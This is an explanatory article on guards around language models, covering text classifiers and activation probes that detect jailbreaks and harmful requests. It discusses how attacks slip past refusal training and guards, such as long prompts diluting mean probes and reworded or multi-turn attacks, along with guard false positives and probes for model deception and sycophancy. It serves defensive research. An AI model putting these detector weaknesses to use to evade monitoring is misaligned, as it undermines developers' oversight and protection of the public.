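# Guards that read a model's activations and guards that read its text: detecting jailbreaks, and when a model knows more than it says

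## What guards around a language model do and what they read

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a conversation, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. In refusal training, companies that offer these models as assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

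Developers place guards around a language model to protect it against jailbreaks. A guard is a classifier, meaning that it sorts exchanges between a user and the model into classes. Most guards are text guards, which are separate language models that read the prompt, the answer or both. Latent safeguards, a newer kind, read activations, the numbers the protected model computes while it handles the conversation. The simplest latent safeguards are small classifiers called probes.

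The developer decides what happens after a guard flags an exchange. The system may refuse the request, cut the answer off partway, or store the exchange for later review. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that pass flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones.

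### Why refusal training is not enough

Refusal training makes a harmful answer less likely but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, so the right prompt can still bring it out. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a large collection of automated jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no protection beyond its training, and the model blocked 14% of them. The researchers had kept only attempts that worked on a model without safety training, so this figure does not describe ordinary harmful requests. In early experiments, they had also trained the model further on successful attacks, but what it learned did not transfer reliably, for example from prose to computer code.

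Newer models do much better. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that also accounts for repeated attempts, in which the model passes only if none of *n* attempts yields unsafe help. The card describes these tests of the model alone as measuring one layer of protection, with classifiers added in production.

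A separate detector is also practical because developers can change it without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that adjusting a classifier to fix a newly found vulnerability often takes one to ten days. Developers can also switch off a detector for some users. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to vetted cyberdefenders, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the guards removed.

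### From a sentence to activations

A programmer whose program hangs might ask a language model, "How do I kill a Python process?" The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, perhaps eight here if the question mark is counted. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. At this stage, "kill" gets the same vector whether the sentence is about a program or a person.

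The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. In the usual design, each layer updates every token's vector by mixing in information only from the tokens before it, so the vector at "kill" never takes in the word "process", which comes later. The vector at the question mark can take in the whole sentence, so the model can combine "kill" with "Python process" there. The model computes its probabilities for the first token of the answer from the last layer's vector at the last position.

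The activations are the vectors a model computes at each layer for each token. For the 8 tokens of this question, a model with 40 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers computes 8 × 40 × 5,000 = 1.6 million numbers. None of them has a label such as "harmless", so anyone who wants to use them to detect harm has to learn from examples which patterns matter.

A text guard is usually a language model itself, with its own layers and activations, but its developers have trained it to produce a verdict instead of an assistant's answer.

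### Text guards and what they read

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which checks whether the user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, which checks whether the answer is unsafe given the request. An input classifier moderates prompts and can act before the model writes anything. An output classifier reads the answer and can catch harm that the prompt did not reveal, but if it reads the answer alone, it may pass text that is harmful only as a reply to a particular question. For that reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

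Most open guards follow a pattern that dates from December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described a guard that Meta had built from Llama 2, its model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Existing moderation tools, which came from moderating online comments, applied a fixed policy and did not distinguish between a user asking for something and an assistant supplying it. Llama Guard receives four things as text: a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. The probability the model gives to the first token of this answer serves as its score.

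Meta's list for Llama Guard had six categories, from violence and hate to criminal planning. Its in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the team used three quarters of them for training. To teach the guard to follow whatever list it was given, the researchers sometimes deleted the category an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". The written policy therefore affects the verdict, and a developer can replace it without retraining the guard, though the guard will apply the new policy less accurately. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.945, where 1 is perfect. On ToxicChat, a public set of user prompts labelled under different rules, it scored 0.626, which was still higher than the two moderation services it was compared with.

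Many guards have followed. The table lists open guards that researchers were testing in 2026, and draws mainly on *TRACE* (2026), a comparison from August of that year.

| Guard | Developer | Year | Parameters (billions) | Labelled training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 2023 | 7 | 13,997 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2024 | 2 or 9 | 10,500 |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | 7 | 86,759 |
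| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 2025 | 12 | no figure |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Nvidia | 2025 | 8 | 514,617 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 | 1.19 million |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 2025 | 20 or 120 | no figure |

New guards in 2026 include Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which reads prompts only. Qwen3Guard has one version that judges a finished text and another that judges an answer token by token as it is generated. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists "jailbreak" among Qwen3Guard's categories, alongside topics such as violence and self-harm, so it can flag the form of an attack as well as its subject. Larger guards are not always better. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a test of 14 guards on 79,331 samples, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard caught the largest share of harmful items, 84%, ahead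 of guards three and five times its size.

### How a written policy becomes a guard

The easiest way to build a text guard is to prompt a general-purpose model with the rules. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that in the traditional version, the finished classifier is not given the policy. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes examples that break the policy from those that don't. Changing the policy means relabelling the examples and retraining the classifier.

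OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input each time and reasons through it in writing before giving a verdict, so a developer can revise the rules quickly. But the written reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to send to the internal tool on which it based gpt-oss-safeguard. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

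The first Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic published in January 2025, still use a trained classifier but automate the labelling. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would learn to flag chemistry in general. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers. A second model filters out accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and adding known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The researchers also add harmless conversations from outside contractors.

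From this data the team fine-tuned two classifiers. One reads the input. The other reads the output as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}),$$

the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful ($y=1$), given its first $T'$ tokens. Training compares this estimate with the label of the complete answer at every position. In use, the system stops the answer the first time the estimate crosses a set limit, and it cannot take the decision back. What counts is therefore the highest estimate so far. The researchers had training shift gradually from scoring each position separately to scoring this running maximum, since starting with the maximum can make training unstable.

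Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, whose results are easily confused. People attacked the first, a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 testers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which would work on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, a rate too high for a commercial product.

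The second system used smaller classifiers, more permitted categories and new limits. Automated jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. These figures made the method look usable, but they come from a system that no human testers had attacked. Anthropic later opened a related system to a public challenge with eight questions. Of the 339 people who got past the guard on the first question, four got past it on all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more.

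### Errors, thresholds and rare harm

A guard produces a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the guard flags an exchange. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, so neither rate means much alone. On one test set in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 38% of harmful items and flagged 8% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard 4 missed 16% and flagged 24%, so the newer guard was not clearly better. Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety did improve on Llama Guard 4, since it also missed 16% but flagged only 11% of harmless items.

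Developers usually choose an acceptable false-positive rate first. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the false-positive rate by at most half a percentage point on one set of everyday conversations. They set looser limits for two harder sets.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare guards without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag far too much to be usable, it can make a guard look better than it would be in use. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested WildGuard on 647 indirectly worded harmful requests. Its AUROC was 0.96, but it caught 54% of the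 harmful requests at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

Even a 1% false-positive rate would be too high for most services, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- harmful exchanges flagged: 95
- harmless exchanges flagged: 0.1% of 999,900, or about 1,000
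- share of flags that are right: 95 / 1,095, or about 9%

So roughly ten out of eleven flags fall on people who did nothing wrong, even though the guard catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in a thousand. At a false-positive rate of 1%, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. At 0.01%, about half would be. This is why developers work so hard to lower the false-positive rate by small fractions of a percent, and why it matters whether a flag leads to a refusal or only a second check.

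False alarms also cluster in particular subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions than in traffic as a whole. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a guard that blocked almost all biology queries, and soon began narrowing it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

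### Whose reading the guard uses

Every text guard so far has been a second model that processes the conversation from the beginning. A developer can put the same guard in front of any model, including one whose internals the developer cannot access, and a mistake in the protected model's processing does not automatically become a mistake in the guard's. Running a second model takes extra computation, which developers limit by using guards smaller than the models they protect. But a smaller model may fail to understand a prompt that the larger one handles easily.

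A probe needs no second pass through the text, because the protected model has already computed the activations. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind to its defences against cyberattacks with GPT-5.6, the predecessor of Astra. Unlike a text guard, which interprets the text itself, a probe relies on the protected model's interpretation. It can use whatever that larger model has worked out about a prompt, but it cannot detect a harmful request if the activations do not represent the request as harmful.

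## How a probe turns activations into a decision

To build a probe, a developer runs labelled exchanges through the protected model, records the activations, and looks for a pattern that separates the harmful exchanges from the harmless ones. The probe then scores each token in a new exchange by how closely its activations match that pattern. An exchange may have thousands of tokens, but the guard has to reach one decision about it, so the developer also needs a way to combine the scores and a threshold for the combined score.

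### Collecting labelled activations

Real harmful exchanges are rare, so developers often have language models write the examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half harmless. Much smaller sets can also work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used 3,175 prompts to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

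Synthetic examples can contain words that give away their labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a probe to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. When they asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results relied too much on particular words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a simple word-counting classifier and removed the examples it could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial", because a probe could otherwise score well by detecting those words.

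The developer must also choose which tokens to train the probe on. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe by running the same unfinished factual statement through Llama 3.1 8B twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They recorded activations only from the statement, because the word "deceptive" in the instruction would have revealed the label. For a high-stakes probe, they dropped the formatting tokens that chat software inserts around each message. These tokens made up 53% of a training example and diluted the signal because they were the same in both classes.

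A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, because another model's activations encode information differently. A developer who replaces the protected model can keep the labelled text but has to record new activations and retrain the probe.

### Choosing layers

Most probes read the activations at one layer, which developers often choose by cross-validation. They split the training examples into, say, five parts. At each layer, they fit a probe on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They then keep the layer with the best average result.

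The best layer depends on what the probe detects. In a model with 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that more complex properties become readable in later layers. Their deception examples differed by a single instruction, while the stakes of a conversation depended on the whole situation. For the same high-stakes task in a larger model, McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80. Kramár and colleagues simply used a layer from the middle.

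A developer can also join the vectors from all layers into one long vector. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and found that probes reading fewer layers let more attacks through. However, activations from all layers take up much more storage. In a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 two-byte numbers, a 1,000-token exchange produces about 8 megabytes of activations for one layer and 377 megabytes for all layers. For 70,000 such exchanges, the totals are roughly 0.6 and 26 terabytes. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving single-layer activations to disk, which lets researchers try many probe designs without running the model again. With all layers, recomputing the activations during training can be more practical.

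### Fitting a direction

Each activation vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe picks a direction in this space and measures how far along it each point lies. The simplest method takes the average activation of the harmful examples, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average of the harmless ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s(x) = \theta^\top x.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at one token, and its score $s(x)$ is the sum of its numbers weighted by the entries of $\theta$. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 2) for harmful text and (1, 1) for harmless text. The direction $\theta$ would be the difference between the averages, (3, 1). The point halfway between the averages, (2.5, 1.5), scores 3 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 9, which is a natural starting threshold. A new activation of (3, 2) scores 11, so it falls on the harmful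 side.

The mean-difference method needs no training beyond computing two averages. A logistic probe instead learns its weights $w$ and an offset $b$ by trial and correction, and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y=1$ means harmful. The sum inside the brackets, $z = w^\top x + b$, is called the logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, −1 to 27% and +8 to 99.97%. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

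$$\ell(y, p) = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

which is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Because activations have so many dimensions, a logistic probe can fit its training data too closely. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Developers therefore penalize large weights and test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on, preferably from a different source.

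Logistic regression and the mean difference can give very different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with the example of true and false statements. Suppose the direction for truth is not perpendicular to the direction for some unrelated feature. Variation in that feature then moves points along the truth direction and makes the classes harder to separate. Logistic regression, unlike the mean difference, tilts its direction to cancel this interference, which can improve classification but moves the direction away from truth. A developer can add the tilt to the mean difference $\theta$ by using the score $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each class. With unlimited data and equal variation in both classes, this gives the same direction as logistic regression.

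In practice, the two methods can find very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared them on Llama 3.1 8B in a study of conflicting instructions. Both separated the classes cleanly, but the average cosine similarity of their directions across layers was 0.069 in absolute value, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. So a direction that separates harmful from harmless text may not be the model's only representation of harm, and may not track harm at all.

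Probes can be nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues pass each activation vector through a small neural network, with two layers of 100 units, before computing scores. The network lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can capture.

### Combining the token scores

In "How do I kill a Python process?", a probe might give "kill" a score of +2 and the question mark a score of −3, because only the vector at the question mark can contain information from the whole sentence. The simplest way to handle such disagreement is to use only the last token's score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried adding a question after the prompt, asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, and reading the activations at the end of that question. This encourages the model to gather the relevant information there, but the model has to process the extra text.

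Other methods use every token. The mean gives all tokens equal weight, so a short harmful passage can disappear in a long text. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 score −1 and 10 adjacent ones score +8. The mean is

$$\frac{990 \times (-1) + 10 \times 8}{1{,}000} = -0.91,$$

which is barely different from the −1 of a text with no harmful passage at all. The maximum over all tokens is +8, but the maximum would also be +8 if a single token had scored high by accident.

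The maximum over sliding windows is a compromise. The probe averages the scores in every run of, say, ten adjacent tokens and keeps the highest average. The harmful passage fills one window completely, so the highest average is +8. A single stray token at +8 shares its window with nine tokens at −1, so the highest average is −0.1.

A moving average has a similar effect. It updates a running value $m_t$ at each token:

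$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the newest score $s_t$. The probe takes the highest value that $m_t$ reaches. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$, and *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) used 0.1, which reacts more slowly. That paper also found that baseline probes raised false alarms on harmless exchanges because they gave too much weight to technical terms. Averaging is meant to suppress the isolated spikes in score that such terms cause.

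Attention weighting lets the probe learn which tokens matter. It has two learned vectors: $v$ gives each token's activations $h_t$ a score, and $q$ determines how much that score counts:

$$\frac{\sum_t e^{q^\top h_t}\,(v^\top h_t)}{\sum_t e^{q^\top h_t}}.$$

In one sycophancy example, Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe put 38% of its weight on the token in which the assistant repeated the user's mistake. McKenzie and colleagues also tested softmax weighting, which weights each token by its score. Adjusting the temperature moves the result between the mean and the maximum of the token scores.

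The table shows the results of these methods on the text with ten high-scoring tokens and on a text with only one, somewhere in the middle. The attention row assumes that the probe has learned to give each high-scoring token 20 times the weight of any other token.

| Method | Ten adjacent tokens at +8 | One token at +8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.91 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | +8 | +8 |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | +8 | −0.1 |
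| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | +7.99 | +3.5 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.1 | +4.86 | −0.1 |
| Attention weighting | +0.51 | −0.82 |
| Softmax weighting, temperature 1 | +7.89 | +7.01 |

With a threshold of 0, the windows, the slower moving average and the attention probe flag the first text and pass the second. But attention weights add up to 1, so enough harmless tokens can outweigh a harmful passage. If the ten high-scoring tokens were surrounded by 99,990 others instead of 990, the attention score would fall to −0.98. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two ideas in their preferred probe, which uses attention weights inside each ten-token window and then takes the maximum over windows.

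The best method depends on where the evidence is in the text. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean, softmax and attention probes worked best for detecting high stakes, which often depend on the whole conversation, and that the last-token probe did badly. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final words, so last-token probes worked best. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) also reports better results with the last token than with the mean or the maximum, on texts of at most 512 tokens. That result may not hold for long conversations, where the harmful passage can be far from the end.

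### Long texts and thresholds

Taking a maximum creates a problem of its own. The more tokens a harmless text has, the more chances there are that one of them, or one window, will score above the threshold by accident. If each position had an independent chance $p$ of doing so, a text with $n$ positions would cause a false alarm with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at one in a million, this probability is 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and windows overlap, so the probability rises more slowly in practice. Still, one maximum-based probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged about 1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

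Raising the threshold would remove these false alarms but would also miss more harmful passages, including those in short texts. A developer therefore has to choose the threshold using texts about as long as the ones the guard will handle. Each probe also needs its own threshold. A logistic probe's scores centre on zero, while raw mean-difference scores can centre on any number, so a threshold of 0 may be sensible for a logistic probe but useless for a mean-difference probe.

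Cunningham, Wei and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate in advance, choosing the threshold at which a probe flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Misses had a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2, and all other false alarms 50. Under these weights, flagging an extra 0.1% of a set of ordinary prompts is as bad as missing an extra 1% of a set of attacks. By giving cybersecurity questions a low weight, they chose to tolerate false alarms for security professionals more than for ordinary programmers.

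### Detecting harm while an answer is being written

A guard that reads a model's answer as it appears has to decide before the answer is complete, but its training labels usually cover whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph on laboratory equipment, and only the second goes on to explain how to make a weapon. Every token gets the label of its whole exchange, so the shared paragraph is labeled "harmless" in the first answer and "harmful" in the second.

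If the probe gives the shared paragraph a probability $p$ of harm, its combined loss there is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. An ordinary loss therefore penalizes the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. A 50% forecast that the answer will turn harmful is correct for the training data, where half of the answers with this opening do. But almost no real answers with such an opening turn harmful, and a score that starts at 0.5 has little room to rise when harm appears.

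Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes for their probe. The first is to smooth the logits by averaging each one with those of the 15 tokens before it:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16.$$

Crossing the threshold once is enough to stop an answer, and smoothing makes a single odd token less likely to cause a crossing.

The second change is a softmax-weighted loss, which gives most weight to the positions where the probe's own score is highest:

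$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on these positions. A very high temperature would weight all positions almost equally, and a very low one would put almost all the weight on the highest-scoring position.

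For example, suppose a harmful answer and a harmless answer each have 120 scored positions. The harmful answer opens with 100 harmless positions, which the probe correctly scores −4, followed by 20 harmful ones, which it correctly scores +4. In the harmless answer, the probe scores every position −4 except one, which it wrongly scores +4.

| Answer | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
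|---|---|---|
| Harmful, scored correctly throughout | 3.35 | 0.025 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | 0.05 | 3.86 |

Equal weights penalize the probe heavily for correct scores and hardly at all for an error that would cut off a harmless answer. The softmax weights reverse this. The harmful answer's opening makes up five sixths of its text but receives less than 0.2% of the total weight. In the harmless answer, the one false alarm receives 96%.

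The weights must depend on the signed score, not its absolute value. Otherwise a score of −4 on the opening would get as much weight as a score of +4 on the harmful part, and the original problem would return. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that smoothing and softmax weighting each helped, and that the probe with both let the fewest attacks through.

In use, a moving average replaced the 16-token average because it requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. Attention weighting can also work token by token. Kramár and colleagues show that each pair of learned vectors needs only two stored numbers, the current weighted average and the logarithm of the total weight so far. When a new token arrives, the probe updates both and can discard the token's activations.

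*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trains a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary of the conversation from token to token and learns what to keep in it. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and its computation per token stays the same however long the conversation gets. The summary can connect an early message with a later one. A 16-token average can do this only if the protected model's own activations carry information from the earlier message forward.

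### What a probe costs to run

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per number. For a model with 46 layers of width 4,096, a probe on all layers needs

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 = 376{,}832$$

operations per token, or about 377,000. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a text guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The guard therefore does about 21,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe. A probe on a single layer would need only 8,192 operations per token, but even the all-layer version is so cheap that this saving hardly matters.

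Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use this calculation to show that a probe adds close to zero computation. The calculation leaves out the part of a language model's work that grows with the length of the text, so it slightly understates the computation a text guard needs. It also leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is justified only for the company that already runs the model. An outside organisation would have to run the whole model itself to check the same conversations with a probe, and would lose the saving in computation.

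### Related methods

Several other methods work with a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People can often interpret these features, and a developer can train a classifier on them instead of on the raw activations. But sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and their features may not include the one a developer needs to enforce a safety policy. Other methods, such as short-circuiting, train the protected model itself so that harmful requests no longer lead to harmful answers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that this can have side effects on the model's other abilities and makes later fixes harder. They also tested a classifier that shares all of the model's layers except the last, which it replaces with a retrained copy.

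Rule systems split detection into smaller parts. For *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing payment tools. For each element, they instructed the protected model to think about it while rewriting about 300 short examples, and recorded the activations. A developer combines the elements into rules. The phishing rule, for example, fires if the network detects that the model is creating content and also detects at least one of three other elements: telling someone to click or enter something, telling someone to provide something, or discussing personal information. The developer can see which elements and tokens caused a flag, and can change a rule without retraining the network as long as the new rule uses existing elements.

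GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral 7B took per token. Across nine kinds of misuse, it flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related subjects, but GPT-4.1 had written both these conversations and the training examples. On UltraChat, a separate set of everyday conversations, GAVEL flagged 8.8%, far too many for a guard that refuses requests by itself. This may be because Rozenfeld and colleagues usually let a rule cover the whole conversation, so it can fire when one element appears near the beginning and another near the end. Longer conversations then have more chances for a false alarm, as with a maximum over tokens.

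## Detection, cost and upkeep compared

A probe adds almost no computation to what the protected model already does. A developer choosing a guard also needs to know how many attacks a probe misses that a text guard would catch, how many harmless requests each would flag, and how much work each needs when the model or the rules change. Researchers at Google DeepMind and at Anthropic have tested both kinds of guard on the same prompts, and both groups got the best results by combining the two.

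### Probes and a prompted model on cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models instructed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any guard to detect because a security professional testing a company's own network asks many of the same questions as someone breaking into it, and both can sound like a programmer with an ordinary coding problem.

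Guards often do worse on text unlike their training data, so the researchers tested on nine sets of prompts and left some kinds out of training. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns, and chose thresholds using only short prompts. Very long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks reworded by a language model appeared only in the final test. The ordinary prompts in that test were all about coding, while none of those used to choose thresholds were. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories until the text was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

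The table compares three of the guards. The selected probe is the researchers' preferred design, which combines attention weights with ten-token windows.

| Test set | Selected probe | Mean probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
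| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Reworded attacks missed | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| Weighted test error | 2.64% | 6.18% | 2.04% |

The mean probe missed 99% of the very long attacks because a short harmful request has almost no effect on an average over a million tokens. It rarely raised false alarms on long harmless prompts, but only because it flagged hardly any long prompts. The selected probe missed 3% of the long attacks, half as many as Flash.

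The selected probe also did better than Flash on known jailbreaks. Flash did better on reworded attacks and on multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose becomes clear only gradually. But Flash also flagged more of the harmless security questions and conversations, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more security-related text. Flash, a prompted model, returned a verdict without a score, so the researchers had no threshold to adjust to give both guards the same false-positive rate. Some of the sets also seem small. The rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so 11.5% and 19.7% are probably 7 and 12 conversations out of 61.

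The weighted error in the last row counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On this measure, probes came close to Flash but didn't beat it. The best probe scored 2.38%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers estimate that probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. The better probes beat Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, which scored 3.71%. The paper's text says that a close variant of the selected probe beat every language model in the test, but the results table gives that variant an error of 2.50%, which is worse than both Flash and Pro.

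Most of the improvement over the mean probe came from design. Switching from the mean probe to the best design lowered the test error by about 4 percentage points. Training a probe starts from random weights, and some starting weights give better probes than others, so the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on the validation prompts. Choosing the best version this way typically lowered the test error by 0.3 points.

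Better probe design can also replace expensive training data. An attention probe without windows missed 88% of the long attacks when trained on short text. Training the same kind of probe on long prompts reduced this to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for so many million-token prompts do not fit in the training chips' memory. The selected probe came close to this result with only short training text. A developer has to retrain the probe for every new model, so this design saves money each time.

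The researchers also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It started from a simple attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The best design had a weighted error of 2.53%. It flagged 0.1% of ordinary coding prompts, fewer than Flash did, while the selected probe flagged 0.7%.

### The size of text guard that a probe can match

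A general-purpose Gemini model is expensive to use as a guard, so a developer might prefer a small model trained for the job. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with trained text guards of several sizes in detecting prompts that ask for help with biological weapons.

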